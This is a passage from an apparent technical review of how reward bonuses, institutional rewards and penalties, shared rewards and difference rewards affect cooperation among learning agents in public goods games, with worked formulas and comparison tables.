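An older result seems to favour global signals, though it uses "global" to mean a player's neighbourhood rather than the whole population. In *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied Bush–Mosteller learners, which tend to repeat an action if its payoff meets a preset aspiration and to change it otherwise. Local players judged an action by their own result alone, and global players by the results of their whole neighbourhood. The global players were decisive for cooperation, which the local players failed to sustain. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger conditional cooperation around the global players, which protected the edges of cooperative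 clusters.

A "global" player in that study judges success by its neighbours' payoffs as well as its own, but has no information about the wider population. In the lattice public goods game at r = 4, for example, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives each of its four neighbours 1.6. That counts as a loss if the agent learns only from its own payoff, but as a gain of 5.4 if it learns from the neighbourhood's total.

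The learning process may also need to be local. Zheng and colleagues review work in which spatial reciprocity, the mutual support of neighbouring cooperators, emerged among reinforcement learners only when they played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods.

### The payment for an agent's own action

The table shows how much each design adds to the gain from cooperating at r = 4, where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1. The settings are those of the main experiments, with w = 0.52 for TUC-PPO. The last column shows how many of the 50 runs ended in cooperation, inferred from the published intervals.

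| Signal | Added gain when nobody cooperates | At an even split | When everybody cooperates | Cooperative runs out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPPO-LCR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| LMFPPO-UBP | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| TUC-PPO | 0.42 | 1.25 | 2.08 | 50 |
| GRPO-GCC | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | About 30 |

Cooperation was common only where the added gain at an even split was clearly above 1. The size of the gain doesn't explain everything, because TUC-PPO succeeded more reliably than GRPO-GCC with a smaller gain. Their calculated tipping points are almost the same (0.35 and 0.34), so the difference in reliability probably comes from something else, such as the learning algorithm.

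The researchers chose the strength of each signal, so the table doesn't rank the designs. With ζ = 5 instead of 3, MAPPO-LCR would add 1.25 at every cooperation rate, and all its agents should cooperate at r = 4, even if they all start by defecting.

These signals all reward an agent for its own cooperation. That reward lowers the threshold and doesn't require a count of the whole population. A different group's work is consistent with this. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) left the game and the network unchanged and trained Q-learners on a mixture of payoff and reputation. Giving reputation more weight generally increased cooperation, although the effect depended on how the agents learned. If cooperating raises an agent's reputation, as such models usually assume, reputation also rewards the agent for its own action.

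GCC does differ from the local designs in one outcome, since it leaves some agents defecting. This happens because the bonus falls to zero at full cooperation, but a bonus with that property doesn't require a global count either. A designer could replace g in the bonus with x, the share of an agent's four neighbours who cooperate, and give each cooperator a percentage bonus of ρx(1 − x). In a well-mixed population, the average percentage would be three quarters of the global one.

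On a lattice, the two versions would pay different agents. If cooperators filled one half of the grid and defectors the other, GCC would pay its highest percentage to every cooperator, while the local version would pay only the cooperators on the boundary with the defectors. Running both from the same starting patterns, with ρ adjusted so that the average payments match, would show whether using the global count makes a difference.

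## Rewards and penalties that switch with the level of cooperation

The GCC bonus is largest at an even split and vanishes when nearly everyone defects or nearly everyone cooperates. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, propose a policy with almost the opposite pattern. An institution spends its entire fixed budget on rewarding cooperators while they are in the minority, and on punishing defectors once they are in the minority. Like GCC, this policy depends on the cooperation rate, but with a large enough budget it prevents the population from getting stuck at universal defection.

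### Why a fixed budget is strongest when its targets are few

Chen and colleagues use the public goods game in groups of n players, where each cooperator contributes c. The institution has a budget of δ per group member, or nδ per group. It divides a share w of this budget equally among the group's cooperators and uses the rest to reduce the defectors' payoffs equally. Suppose for now that each unit spent on rewards or penalties changes a player's payoff by one unit.

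In a group of five, a lone cooperator receives the whole reward budget, 5δ. If all five cooperate, each gets only δ. Penalties are instead largest when most of the group cooperates, since a lone defector loses 5δ but each of five defectors loses only δ. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from Pamela Oliver, in which an arts fund needs donations from only 5% of the population. The fund can print the donors' names in a programme, whereas punishing the other 95% would be wasteful.

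Write S(y) for the sum 1 + y + y² + … + yⁿ⁻¹. When groups form at random, the average reward for a cooperator is δS(1 − g) if the whole budget goes to rewards, and the average penalty for a defector is δS(g) if it all goes to penalties. The reward gap is therefore

Δ(g) = −c(1 − r/n) + δ[wS(1 − g) + (1 − w)S(g)].

The first term is what an agent loses by cooperating in the plain game. In groups of five, S(1 − g) falls from 5 to 1 as cooperation spreads, and S(g) rises from 1 to 5.

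### Why the switch is all or nothing

The gap is linear in w, so at any given g it is largest either at w = 1, with everything spent on rewards, or at w = 0, with everything spent on penalties. Rewards are better if S(1 − g) is larger than S(g). The first sum falls with g and the second rises, so they cross only once, and by symmetry this happens at g = 1/2. The institution should therefore switch from rewards to penalties when 50% cooperate. A gradual switch would weaken the incentive at every cooperation rate where it used both.

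The switching point depends on how effective rewards and penalties are, but not on r or the size of the budget. If each unit spent on penalties takes 1.5 units from a defector, while each unit spent on rewards still gives a cooperator one unit, penalties become the better tool at about 38% cooperation.

This proof shows that the policy gives the strongest possible push toward cooperation for a given budget, but not that it reaches full cooperation at the lowest total cost. Chen and colleagues compared the policy's cost numerically with the costs of rewards alone, penalties alone and, on a lattice, one gradual mixture of the two.

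### A worked example

With n = 5, r = 2 and c = 1, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 per group. Rewards are weakest when everyone cooperates and each agent receives δ, so rewards alone guarantee full cooperation only if δ exceeds 0.6. Penalties are weakest when everyone defects, and penalties alone also require δ above 0.6. The switching policy is weakest when half the agents cooperate, where S(½) = 1.9375, so δ only has to exceed 0.6/1.9375, or about 0.31.

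With a budget of 0.31 per head, the reward gap under each policy is:

| Cooperation rate g | Rewards only | Penalties only | Switching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.95 | −0.29 | +0.95 |
| 0.25 | +0.35 | −0.19 | +0.35 |
| 0.50 | just above 0 | just above 0 | just above 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| 1 | −0.29 | +0.95 | +0.95 |

Rewards alone raise cooperation from zero to about half the population, where it stalls because the budget is spread over too many cooperators. Penalties alone can raise cooperation from half the population to all of it, but can't get it to half. The switching policy therefore uses rewards until about half the population cooperates, and penalties after that.

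A budget that is too small can leave the population short of full cooperation. Below 0.12 per head, universal defection is the only stable state. Between 0.12 and 0.31, the population has a stable mixture with fewer than half cooperating and a tipping point above one half. At 0.22, for example, a population that starts with few cooperators settles at about 31% cooperation, and only one that starts above 69% reaches full cooperation. The policy is weakest at an even split, where GCC pays its highest percentage.

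In laboratory experiments, players who can both reward and punish also tend to start with rewards and move to penalties, but Chen and colleagues point out that they usually do so as contributions fall. The recommended policy in the model is to use rewards when defection is widespread and switch to penalties as contributions rise.

### The policy on a lattice

Chen and colleagues also simulated a 100 × 100 lattice of agents that imitate others according to the Fermi rule. Each agent plays in five groups, as in the GRPO-GCC experiments. The institution counts cooperators in each group separately, so it can reward in one part of the lattice while punishing in another.

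Each simulation started with a single cooperator at r = 2. With rewards alone and a budget of 0.22, cooperators spread in fragmented islands with defectors among them, and never took over. With penalties alone and a budget of 0.75, cooperators formed one solid cluster that grew until no defectors were left. The switching policy achieved full cooperation with a budget of 0.22, which is too small to do so in a well-mixed population. Rewards first produced scattered islands of cooperators. Where cooperators reached a local majority, the institution switched to penalties, and the islands grew into solid clusters during what Chen and colleagues call a "booster stage".

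Counting cooperators locally established full cooperation more readily than counting them over the whole lattice. The payoffs suggest why. Suppose cooperators fill a solid block but make up less than half of the population. An institution that uses the global count pays rewards everywhere, and inside the block five cooperators share each group's budget, so each gets only δ per group. If δ is less than the cost of cooperating, defectors can invade the block. An institution that uses local counts would punish defectors there, and the first defector to appear would lose 5δ in each group.

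After a single defector appeared among cooperators, restoring full cooperation with rewards cost between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much as with penalties or the switching policy. Rewards go to thousands of agents who were already cooperating, so the difference grows with the population.

The switching policy also cost less than the gradual mixture and worked under a wider range of conditions. But the mixture set the share of its budget spent on rewards equal to the cooperation rate, so it shifted in the wrong direction, toward rewards as cooperators became common. A gradual change from rewards to penalties would have been a harder test of the switching policy.

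All these agents imitate their neighbours. An agent that compares its own two actions, as GRPO agents do, could get no incentive from the institution when its own choice determines whether cooperators are the majority. Suppose two of its four groupmates cooperate. If it cooperates too, cooperators are the majority, so the institution pays no rewards. If it defects, they are the minority, so the institution imposes no penalties. Basing the switch on the number of cooperators in the previous round would avoid this.

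### What each signal costs at r = 4

The comparison with GCC is simplest in a well-mixed version of the lattice game at r = 4, where each agent plays in five groups and cooperating lowers its total payoff by 5 − r = 1. A reward that raises the gain from cooperating by u costs an average of ug per agent, because only the share g who cooperate receive it. A penalty of the same size applies only to defectors, so it costs an average of u(1 − g) per agent. Rewards are therefore cheaper when g is below one half, and penalties are cheaper when g is above one half.

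The table compares three signals: GCC at ρ = 1, a constant bonus of 1.01 for every cooperator, and the switching policy with a budget of 0.52 per head, just above the minimum of 1/1.9375. The first number in each pair is the amount the signal adds to the gain from cooperating, and the second is the spending per head of population.

| Cooperation rate g | GCC | Constant bonus | Switching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
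| 0 | 0; 0 | 1.01; 0 | 2.60; 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05; 0.01 | 1.01; 0.10 | 2.13; 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.56; 0.14 | 1.01; 0.25 | 1.59; 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 1.75; 0.88 | 1.01; 0.51 | 1.01; 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 2.06; 1.55 | 1.01; 0.76 | 1.59; 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 1.21; 1.09 | 1.01; 0.91 | 2.13; 0.21 |
| 1 | 0; 0 | 1.01; 1.01 | 2.60; 0 |

Cooperation grows only where the added gain is above 1. At GCC's upper stable state of 92% cooperation, the bonus averages exactly 1 per cooperator, or about 0.92 per agent. The constant bonus, which prevents the population from getting stuck at universal defection, comes to 1.01 per agent once everyone cooperates. GCC therefore hands out about 0.09 less per agent, but agents earn 13.8 each from the game instead of 15.

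The switching policy also removes the trap. It costs at most about 0.50 per head, and nothing when nobody defects. Learning agents that still explore would keep the cost slightly above zero because they would sometimes defect. If they defected 1% of the time, about 5% of groups would contain a defector, and the penalties would cost about 0.03 per head.

GCC is thus weakest when cooperation is very low or very high, which is where the switching policy is strongest. This difference matters most when cooperation is low. Under the switching policy, the first cooperator in a population of defectors receives about 2.6, which more than covers its loss of 1, and the institution has to pay only that one agent.

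A bonus that fades limits spending when cooperation needs little or no support. At r = 5.5, GCC would pay nothing once everyone cooperated, while the constant bonus would still pay each agent 1.01. At r = 4.6, GCC costs only about 0.39 per agent at its upper stable state. A fading bonus also suits a designer who cannot or will not impose penalties.

But this argument justifies fading the bonus only when cooperation is high. When cooperators are rare, their bonuses add up to very little, so letting the bonus fade there reduces the total by almost nothing and creates the trap. A bonus that stayed just above 1 until nearly everyone cooperated, and faded only then, would keep most of the reduction without the trap.

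### How strong the incentive should be

Chen and colleagues fixed the budget per head and asked how to spend it. Later researchers also varied the size of the incentive and looked for the cheapest way to reach a target level of cooperation.

Wang, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games*, use a two-player game in which cooperating costs c. An incentive adds u to the gain from cooperating, and they find that u = 2c is best at every cooperation rate. Under the replicator equation, cooperation rises at a speed proportional to u − c, so each small rise takes time proportional to 1/(u − c). They measure cost by the square of spending, so the cost of that rise is proportional to u²/(u − c), which is smallest at u = 2c. The same value is best on regular networks, where every agent has the same number of neighbours. Wang,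 Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, likewise find that the best reward and the best penalty on such networks are equal and constant over time.

The factor of two comes from squaring the cost. If the cost were simply the total amount spent, each small rise in cooperation would require spending proportional to u/(u − c), which keeps falling as u grows, so the cheapest plan would be a very strong incentive for a very short time. GRPO agents respond to the sign of the gap and not its size, so they need an incentive only slightly above c, and a stronger one wouldn't speed up the change.

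Wang, Cao and Chen also let the institution reward and punish at the same time, in a proportion fixed at the start. The best proportion depends on the starting and target levels of cooperation. By their formulas, penalties alone cost least for raising cooperation from 50% to 99%, rewards alone for raising it from 1% to 50%, and an equal mixture for raising it from 10% to 90%. If the institution could change the proportion along the way, then by the same cost formula it would spend least by using rewards below 50% cooperation and penalties above it, as in the switching policy.

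*Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (2026) shows that, in such models, a target of exactly 100% cooperation would take infinitely long to reach from any mixed starting point.

*Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) had already calculated the best reward schedule and the best penalty schedule separately for the public goods game. Each adds an incentive of exactly twice what an agent loses by cooperating, so the population follows the same path under both. But with n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, raising cooperation from 50% to 99% costs 68.57 with rewards and 7.79 with penalties. These figures square the budgets before adding them up, which exaggerates the difference. Without squaring, the totals are about 39 for rewards and 13 for penalties.

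### Finite populations and the welfare of the agents

In a finite population of imitators, chance can carry either strategy to fixation, meaning that everyone adopts it. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, suppose that new strategies appear only rarely and ask how large an incentive must be for cooperation to prevail a share ω of the time. It has to cover the average payoff disadvantage of cooperators plus

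ln[ω/(1 − ω)] / [(N − 1)β],

where N is the population size and β measures how strongly imitators respond to payoff differences. With N = 100, β = 1 and a target of 99%, the extra amount is about 0.05. With β = 0.1 it is 0.46, because weakly responsive imitators need a clearer advantage.

Duong and colleagues assume that the institution knows how many agents cooperate, and let it choose the cheaper option at each step, either rewarding every cooperator or punishing every defector. When rewards and penalties are equally effective, the choice switches when half the agents cooperate. This resembles the switching policy, but each target receives a fixed amount instead of a share of a fixed budget. At r = 4 in the lattice game, rewards and penalties of 1.01 would cost about 0.10 per head at 10% or 90% cooperation, compared with 0.21 for the switching policy, and about 0.50 at an even split. Duong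 and colleagues' policy would be the cheaper of the two for agents that respond only to the sign of the gap.

A larger incentive can also cost less in total. In the prisoner's dilemma with responsive imitators, Duong and colleagues found that the expected cost first rises with the size of the incentive, then drops sharply, and finally rises again. They suggest the drop occurs because many players switch to cooperation. An institution that raised its incentive cautiously could therefore stop at the first peak, just before the cost drops.

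Penalties use up the institution's money and also lower the agents' payoffs. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, measure welfare as the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends. If each unit spent changes an agent's payoff by one unit, a reward is only a transfer from the institution to the cooperator. With a one-unit penalty, the institution spends one unit and the defector loses another, so the total loss is two units.

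Rewards usually lead to higher welfare than penalties. Nguyen and colleagues compare the two at equal efficiency, defined as the change in an agent's payoff for each unit the institution spends. Their formula implies that in a population of 100, rewards give higher welfare whenever efficiency is above about 0.09. The best level of penalty was often zero, and they found a positive one only when the benefit of cooperation was exceptionally large, such as 25 times its cost.

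These results are compatible with the finding that penalties require a smaller budget, because Wang and colleagues count only the institution's spending, while Nguyen and colleagues also count the effects on the agents. The two measures differ most when an incentive has to be used often. If penalties deter defection so well that the institution seldom imposes them, both the institution and the agents lose little.

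Nguyen and colleagues prove that the welfare-maximising reward is either zero or close to the amount that just closes the payoff gap, provided rewards don't add more to payoffs than they cost. In the lattice game at r = 4, that amount is about 1, close to the constant bonus in the table. With weakly responsive imitators, the best reward is zero because paying for cooperation changes too little behaviour to be worthwhile. The earlier *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) also found a large difference between the incentive that minimises cost and the one that maximises welfare.

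### Agents that keep exploring

In evolutionary models, mutation plays much the same role as random exploration does in learning. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025) add mutation to the budget model of Chen and colleagues, but keep the division between rewards and penalties fixed. The model can then have up to four equilibria, so the outcome can still depend on the starting point. With a large enough budget, there is a stable state in which more than half of the population cooperates. Cooperation in that state is highest with penalties alone, lower with a mixture and lowest with rewards alone.

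This order depends on which type of agent is rare. When most of the population cooperates, mutation keeps producing a few defectors, and penalties concentrate the budget on them. But Balabanova and colleagues also describe earlier work that judged incentives by the group's average payoff. In that work, rewards became the best choice as errors grew more common, because frequent errors led to frequent penalties.

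Penalties can also drive agents away if they are free not to take part. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models firms that can commit in advance to adopting different technologies. An institution rewards firms that keep the commitment or punishes those that break it. Rewards produced more coordination than punishments at every budget the researchers tried. Although this is a coordination game rather than a public goods game, the result suggests a limit of the switching policy, which assumes that defectors can't avoid a penalty by staying out.

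Some evidence also comes from reinforcement learning. In *Synergistic effects of adaptive reward and reinforcement learning rules on cooperation*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023) trained Q-learners on the public goods game. Cooperation collapsed without an added incentive and rose significantly with an adaptive reward. It was highest at a particular reward cost, so a higher cost didn't always produce more cooperation. The study supports adaptive rewards in general but doesn't test a switch to penalties. No published study seems to have trained GRPO agents on a lattice under the switching policy.

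### Who pays

In a simulation, a bonus is a number that the designer adds to an agent's reward, and it uses up no resources. The designer needs to budget for bonuses when the reward is something real, such as money or computing time, or when the designer wants the agents' rewards to add up to what the game produces.

Most of these models assume that someone outside the population pays for the incentives. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* states that the rewards come from an external budget, so they don't reduce the agents' payoffs. With peer incentives, *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) explains, cooperators pay out of their own payoffs to reward or punish one another. A cooperator who leaves this to others earns more than one who pays, which creates a second social dilemma.

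The agents can fund an institution without this problem if everyone pays the same amount. Chen and colleagues found that an equal entrance fee or poll tax leaves the dynamics unchanged, because it lowers the payoffs of cooperators and defectors equally. GCC could balance its budget this way. At r = 4, a tax of about 0.92 on every agent would cover the bonus at the upper stable state. The institution would have to collect the tax after calculating the bonus, because taking it out of the payoff that the bonus multiplies would make the bonus smaller.

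An equal tax is neutral only if an agent's choice doesn't noticeably change how much it owes, as on a lattice of 40,000 agents. If a group of five instead had to split exactly what it spent on bonuses, an agent that cooperated for a bonus of 1.01 would pay back a fifth of it and keep 0.81. To offset a loss of 1, the bonus would have to exceed 1.25. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fixing the budget in advance, so each agent pays the same whatever it does.

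In these models, the institution pays to impose a penalty, and nobody receives what the defector loses. If the institution collected that loss as a fine, it could use the money to fund rewards or lower the tax. Penalties would then reduce welfare less, and the case for rewards over penalties would be weaker.

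## Paying each agent by how the whole group does

The GCC bonus, the fine and the switching policy all require someone to label each action as cooperation or defection. A designer can avoid this by basing each agent's reward on the group's welfare, meaning the total or average of everyone's payoffs, so that an action earns more if it helps the group. The scheme also needs no outside budget if the agents pool part of their payoffs and redistribute it, as under a flat income tax with equal refunds.

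### How much weight the group needs

Suppose each agent in a group of n learns from a mixture of its own payoff, with weight 1 − w, and the group's average payoff, with weight w. In the public goods game, contributing changes an agent's own payoff by r/n − 1 and the group's average by (r − 1)/n. The reward gap is therefore

Δ = (1 − w)(r/n − 1) + w(r − 1)/n,

which is positive when

w > (n − r)/(n − 1).

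With five players and r = 4, the group's average needs a weight of more than 25%. At exactly 25%, each agent keeps 80% of its own payoff, 75% directly and 5% as its fifth of the shared part. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same condition in terms of the share of its own payoff an agent keeps while the others split the rest. That share must be below r/n, which is 80% here.

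The gap doesn't depend on the cooperation rate, so there is no tipping point. Once w is large enough, an agent earns more reward by cooperating than by defecting, whether it would be the first cooperator or is the last defector. The "team" term in TUC-PPO lacks this property because it leaves out the benefit a cooperator gives to others.

The weight needed depends heavily on group size, and on what happens to r as the group grows:

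| Group size | Weight needed if r stays at 4 | Weight needed if r is 0.8 times group size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 67% | 22% |
| 100 | 97% | 20% |

If r stays at 4, a larger group divides the same benefit among more agents, so each contributor gets less back and a single contribution barely changes the group's average. If r grows in proportion to the group, each contributor still gets 0.8 back and the required weight hardly changes.

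*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) instead adds a fraction of the group's total payoff to each agent's own. The fraction needed is (1 − r/n)/(r − 1), or about 0.07 for five players at r = 4. At that r, the fraction rises with group size but never exceeds one third, because one agent's effect on the total, unlike its effect on the average, doesn't shrink as the group grows. On the lattice at r = 4, a cooperator loses 1 and adds 15 to the total, so one fifteenth of the total is enough. Using the average payoff of all 40,000 agents instead would require giving it a weight of more than 99.96%.

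### Sharing with the agents who matter

Most of that weight is wasted, because each agent shares reward with thousands of others that don't affect it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) looks for the transfers that let agents keep as much of their own reward as possible while making cooperation the better choice whatever the others do.

In one of their examples, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the others' rewards by 3 in total. If that benefit is spread equally over everyone else in a group of n agents, each can keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its rewards before cooperating leaves it worse off. This is 75% for two agents, 25% for ten and about 3% for a hundred. But if the agents form a ring in which each one's cooperation benefits only the next, they can keep 75% however many there are, with each giving the other quarter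 to the agent whose cooperation benefits it.

The lattice lies between these two cases. At r = 4, a cooperator gives 1.6 to each of the eight agents surrounding it and 0.8 to each of the four agents two steps away in a straight line. If agents share payoffs only with the surrounding eight, cooperating is worthwhile as long as they keep less than about 62% of their own payoffs. If they share equally with the whole population, that limit falls to 0.04%.

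For irregular games, Willis and colleagues (2023) find the transfers with a linear program. Its solving time roughly tripled with each added player and reached 86 seconds with 17 players, so finding the transfers for a large population requires a game with some regularity that simplifies the calculation.

### Why a shared reward is hard to learn from

Even when a shared reward favours cooperation, an agent may struggle to detect this. Suppose all 40,000 agents on the lattice choose by coin toss at r = 4. The number of cooperators then typically varies by 100 from round to round, so the total payoff varies by 1,500, while one agent's choice changes that total by only 15. An agent comparing rounds in which it cooperated with rounds in which it defected would need about 160,000 rounds for the difference to reach two standard errors. It would need only about 90 rounds to detect from its own payoff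 that defecting raises that payoff by 1.

Credit assignment is the problem of tracing a shared reward back to individual actions. In this example, the number of rounds needed is four times the number of agents. Bagnell and Ng prove in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005) that, in the worst case, the number of rounds must grow at least roughly linearly with the number of agents for any algorithm that learns from the global reward alone.

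Their proof uses a very simple task. Each of n agents has two actions, one of which is right, and the algorithm sees only the fraction of agents that chose correctly. Each trial can return one of n + 1 values, so m trials can distinguish at most (n + 1)^m cases. But there are 2^n possible combinations of right actions. A near-optimal policy therefore requires at least

(0.32n − 1.4)/ln(n + 1)

trials. Bagnell and Ng suggest that a system of 100,000 traffic lights might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. The bound itself comes to about 2,800 days, because of the logarithm.

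If the algorithm also sees each agent's own reward, the number of trials can grow with only the logarithm of n, provided that each agent directly influences few others and the agents explore enough. In the proof, a central program uses all the local rewards to model the whole system and chooses the policy with the highest total, so the agents don't pursue their own rewards. Bagnell and Ng also let agents learn directly from their own rewards in a simulated computer network. Those agents learned much faster than with the global reward, but nothing guaranteed that they would reach the best outcome for the group, and in the public goods game agents trained this way would learn to defect.

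Another approach is to remove the other agents' influence from the signal. In *All learning is local* (2003), Chang, Ho and Kaelbling have each agent treat the global reward as the sum of a fixed reward for its own situation and a background term that drifts over time. The agent estimates both with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, and learns from the estimate of its own reward.

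In a test with ten agents whose actions didn't affect one another, most of the filtering agents quickly found the best policy, and three settled on a slightly worse one. Among ordinary Q-learners, about half found the best policy early. When the others caught up, the global reward rose for reasons unrelated to the early learners' actions, and the early learners "unlearned" their good behaviour.

The filter works well when the background changes slowly. On the lattice, agents that still choose at random would shift the total by thousands from one round to the next, so the filter would have no slow drift to track.

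### Paying for the difference an agent makes

A difference reward removes the part of the group's result that doesn't depend on the agent being paid. Wolpert and Tumer, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), propose paying each agent the group's result minus the result the group would have had without that agent. They call this the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

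Take the five-player game at r = 4, with three of the other players contributing. Each contribution adds 3 to the group's total:

| | Player contributes | Player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own payoff | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Group total | 12 | 9 |
| Group total without the player's contribution | 9 | 9 |
| Difference reward | 3 | 0 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 0.2, while contributing raises its difference reward by 3. Contributing also raises the group total by 3, but that total changes by 3 whenever another player switches. The difference reward is 3 for contributing and 0 for defecting whatever the others do, so a learner can see the effect of its choice in a single round.

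Because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, any change in that action that raises the difference reward raises the group's result by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* applies this argument to every reward of the form "group result minus something the agent can't influence". One variant, which *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the "aristocrat" utility, compares the agent's action with its average action instead of with the agent's absence.

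GRPO-GCC already does most of what this approach requires, because it compares each agent's possible actions while holding the rest of the lattice fixed. If the designer replaced the agent's own payoff with the combined payoff of the agent and the twelve others who share its groups, cooperation would score higher than defection whenever r is above 1, even without a bonus.

Computing a difference reward requires knowing what the group's result would have been if the agent had acted differently. This is easy in the linear public goods game, because each contribution always adds r − 1 to the total. Other settings require either a formula for the group's result and the other agents' actions, or a simulator that can replay the same moment. The simulator needs one extra run per agent, so the computation again grows with the population. A plain team reward can also require a lot of information.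 *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that every router in a large communication network would need to know the throughput of the entire network at each step.

Difference rewards can still leave a population stuck when no single agent can improve the group's result alone. In the three-player threshold game described earlier, everyone gets 3.5 if at least two players contribute, and contributing costs 1. The second contribution raises the total by 9.5, but the first lowers it by 1. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium under both the difference reward and the group total, although the tipping point in a well-mixed population falls from 17% to 5%. A method called D++ addresses this by adding imaginary copies of the agent and measuring how the group's result changes.

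### Recent tests of credit assignment

Experiments from 2026 support exact difference rewards more strongly than learned or approximate versions. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained eight simulated firefighting units with the same algorithm under different reward schemes. The simulator could replay each step with the same random spread of fire but without one unit's action. The burn score, which measures how much burned and for how long, was 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs.

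A common substitute for replay is a neural network that predicts the group's return for each action an agent might take. It did no better than the shared reward. The networks Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's return well, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. A small relative error in the predicted total can be much larger than one agent's effect on it.

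The benefit is less consistent for language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the final answer. With a shared reward, the Thinker gets credit even when the Solver would have succeeded alone. Their method therefore rewards the Thinker for the pair's result minus the Solver's result without help. With GRPO, this raised accuracy on a test of 500 mathematics problems by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over the shared reward for all four base models. On a smaller test, where one question is worth 2.5 points, three models improved by 10 to 15 points and one lost 12.5. The method also used more computation than the shared reward.

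In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), a shared reward worked well enough to make difference rewards unnecessary. Removing one agent's findings to compute its difference reward gave the model that writes the final report unfamiliar input, so the reward partly measured how well that model handled the missing findings, as well as what the agent had contributed.

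These three tasks are cooperative from the start, so they test whether agents can learn from a group reward but not whether that reward overcomes an incentive to defect.

### Teams and credo

Agents can also share rewards with only part of the population. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided agents into teams whose members receive the team's average reward. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, where a cooperator gives up c and its partner gains b. Radke and colleagues calculate that cooperating is in an agent's interest if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), assuming agents choose without knowing their partner's team.

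With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. In a population of five teams of six, the chance was only one fifth, yet agents learned to cooperate with both teammates and outsiders. With b = 2, they cooperated with teammates but defected against outsiders.

The formula doesn't quite match the training, which averaged all rewards over the team. The formula splits gains between two teammates but subtracts all of c from an agent that helps an outsider. With averaging, the threshold is c/b, which is exactly one fifth when b = 5. But the agents could see their partner's team, so they would still have done best by helping only teammates. They didn't do this, possibly because helping an outsider lowered an agent's team reward by only a sixth of c, which may have been too little to notice among the larger rewards at b = 5.

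A year later, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, let each agent weigh three things: its own reward (ψ), its team's average (φ) and the whole population's average (ω). They call these weights the agent's credo. For teams of m agents in a population of N, and a chance ν of meeting a teammate, averaging the rewards as in training makes cooperation pay when

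φ(νb − c)/m + ω(b − c)/N > ψc.

The published condition differs because it again splits shared gains between two players. Under either condition, even a modest weight on an agent's own reward usually favours defection. In the experiments, however, agents with a strong team focus and 20% self-interest still cooperated when c was low.

In a more complex game, some self-interest helped. Cleanup has a river that agents must keep clean for apples to grow in an orchard, but only picking apples earns a reward. Six agents that shared all rewards equally tended to send four to the river and two to the orchard, which left too few pickers. When they put 20% of the weight on their own reward and 80% on the population's, two cleaned and four picked, and the average reward rose by 33%. An agent gains one sixth of a point from picking an apple under equal sharing, and one third with the 20% weight. The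 stronger signal probably made picking easier to learn, while the shared part still rewarded the cleaners.

Later work by Willis and colleagues (2025) supports this finding with seven agents, each with its own policy. They first trained the agents until they behaved selfishly, then increased reward sharing step by step. Full cooperation returned when agents kept about 25% of their own reward in Cleanup and about 29% in Commons Harvest, where overharvesting destroys the apple patches. Equal sharing would leave them 14%. In follow-up runs, results in both games were best at these levels of self-interest rather than with equal sharing.

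The agents' starting point also mattered. Agents that had never played with others learned to cooperate while keeping a slightly larger share than the selfish agents could keep. The shares are approximate because each setting had only five runs.

### Comparing rewards with others

An inequity-averse agent compares its reward with the rewards of others. In the standard formulation, it subtracts from its own reward α times the average amount by which others are ahead of it (envy) and β times the average amount by which it is ahead of others (guilt).

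In the five-player game, a defector always earns exactly 1 more than a contributor in the same group. In a well-mixed population at r = 4, the gap is therefore

Δ(g) = −0.2 − α(1 − g) + βg.

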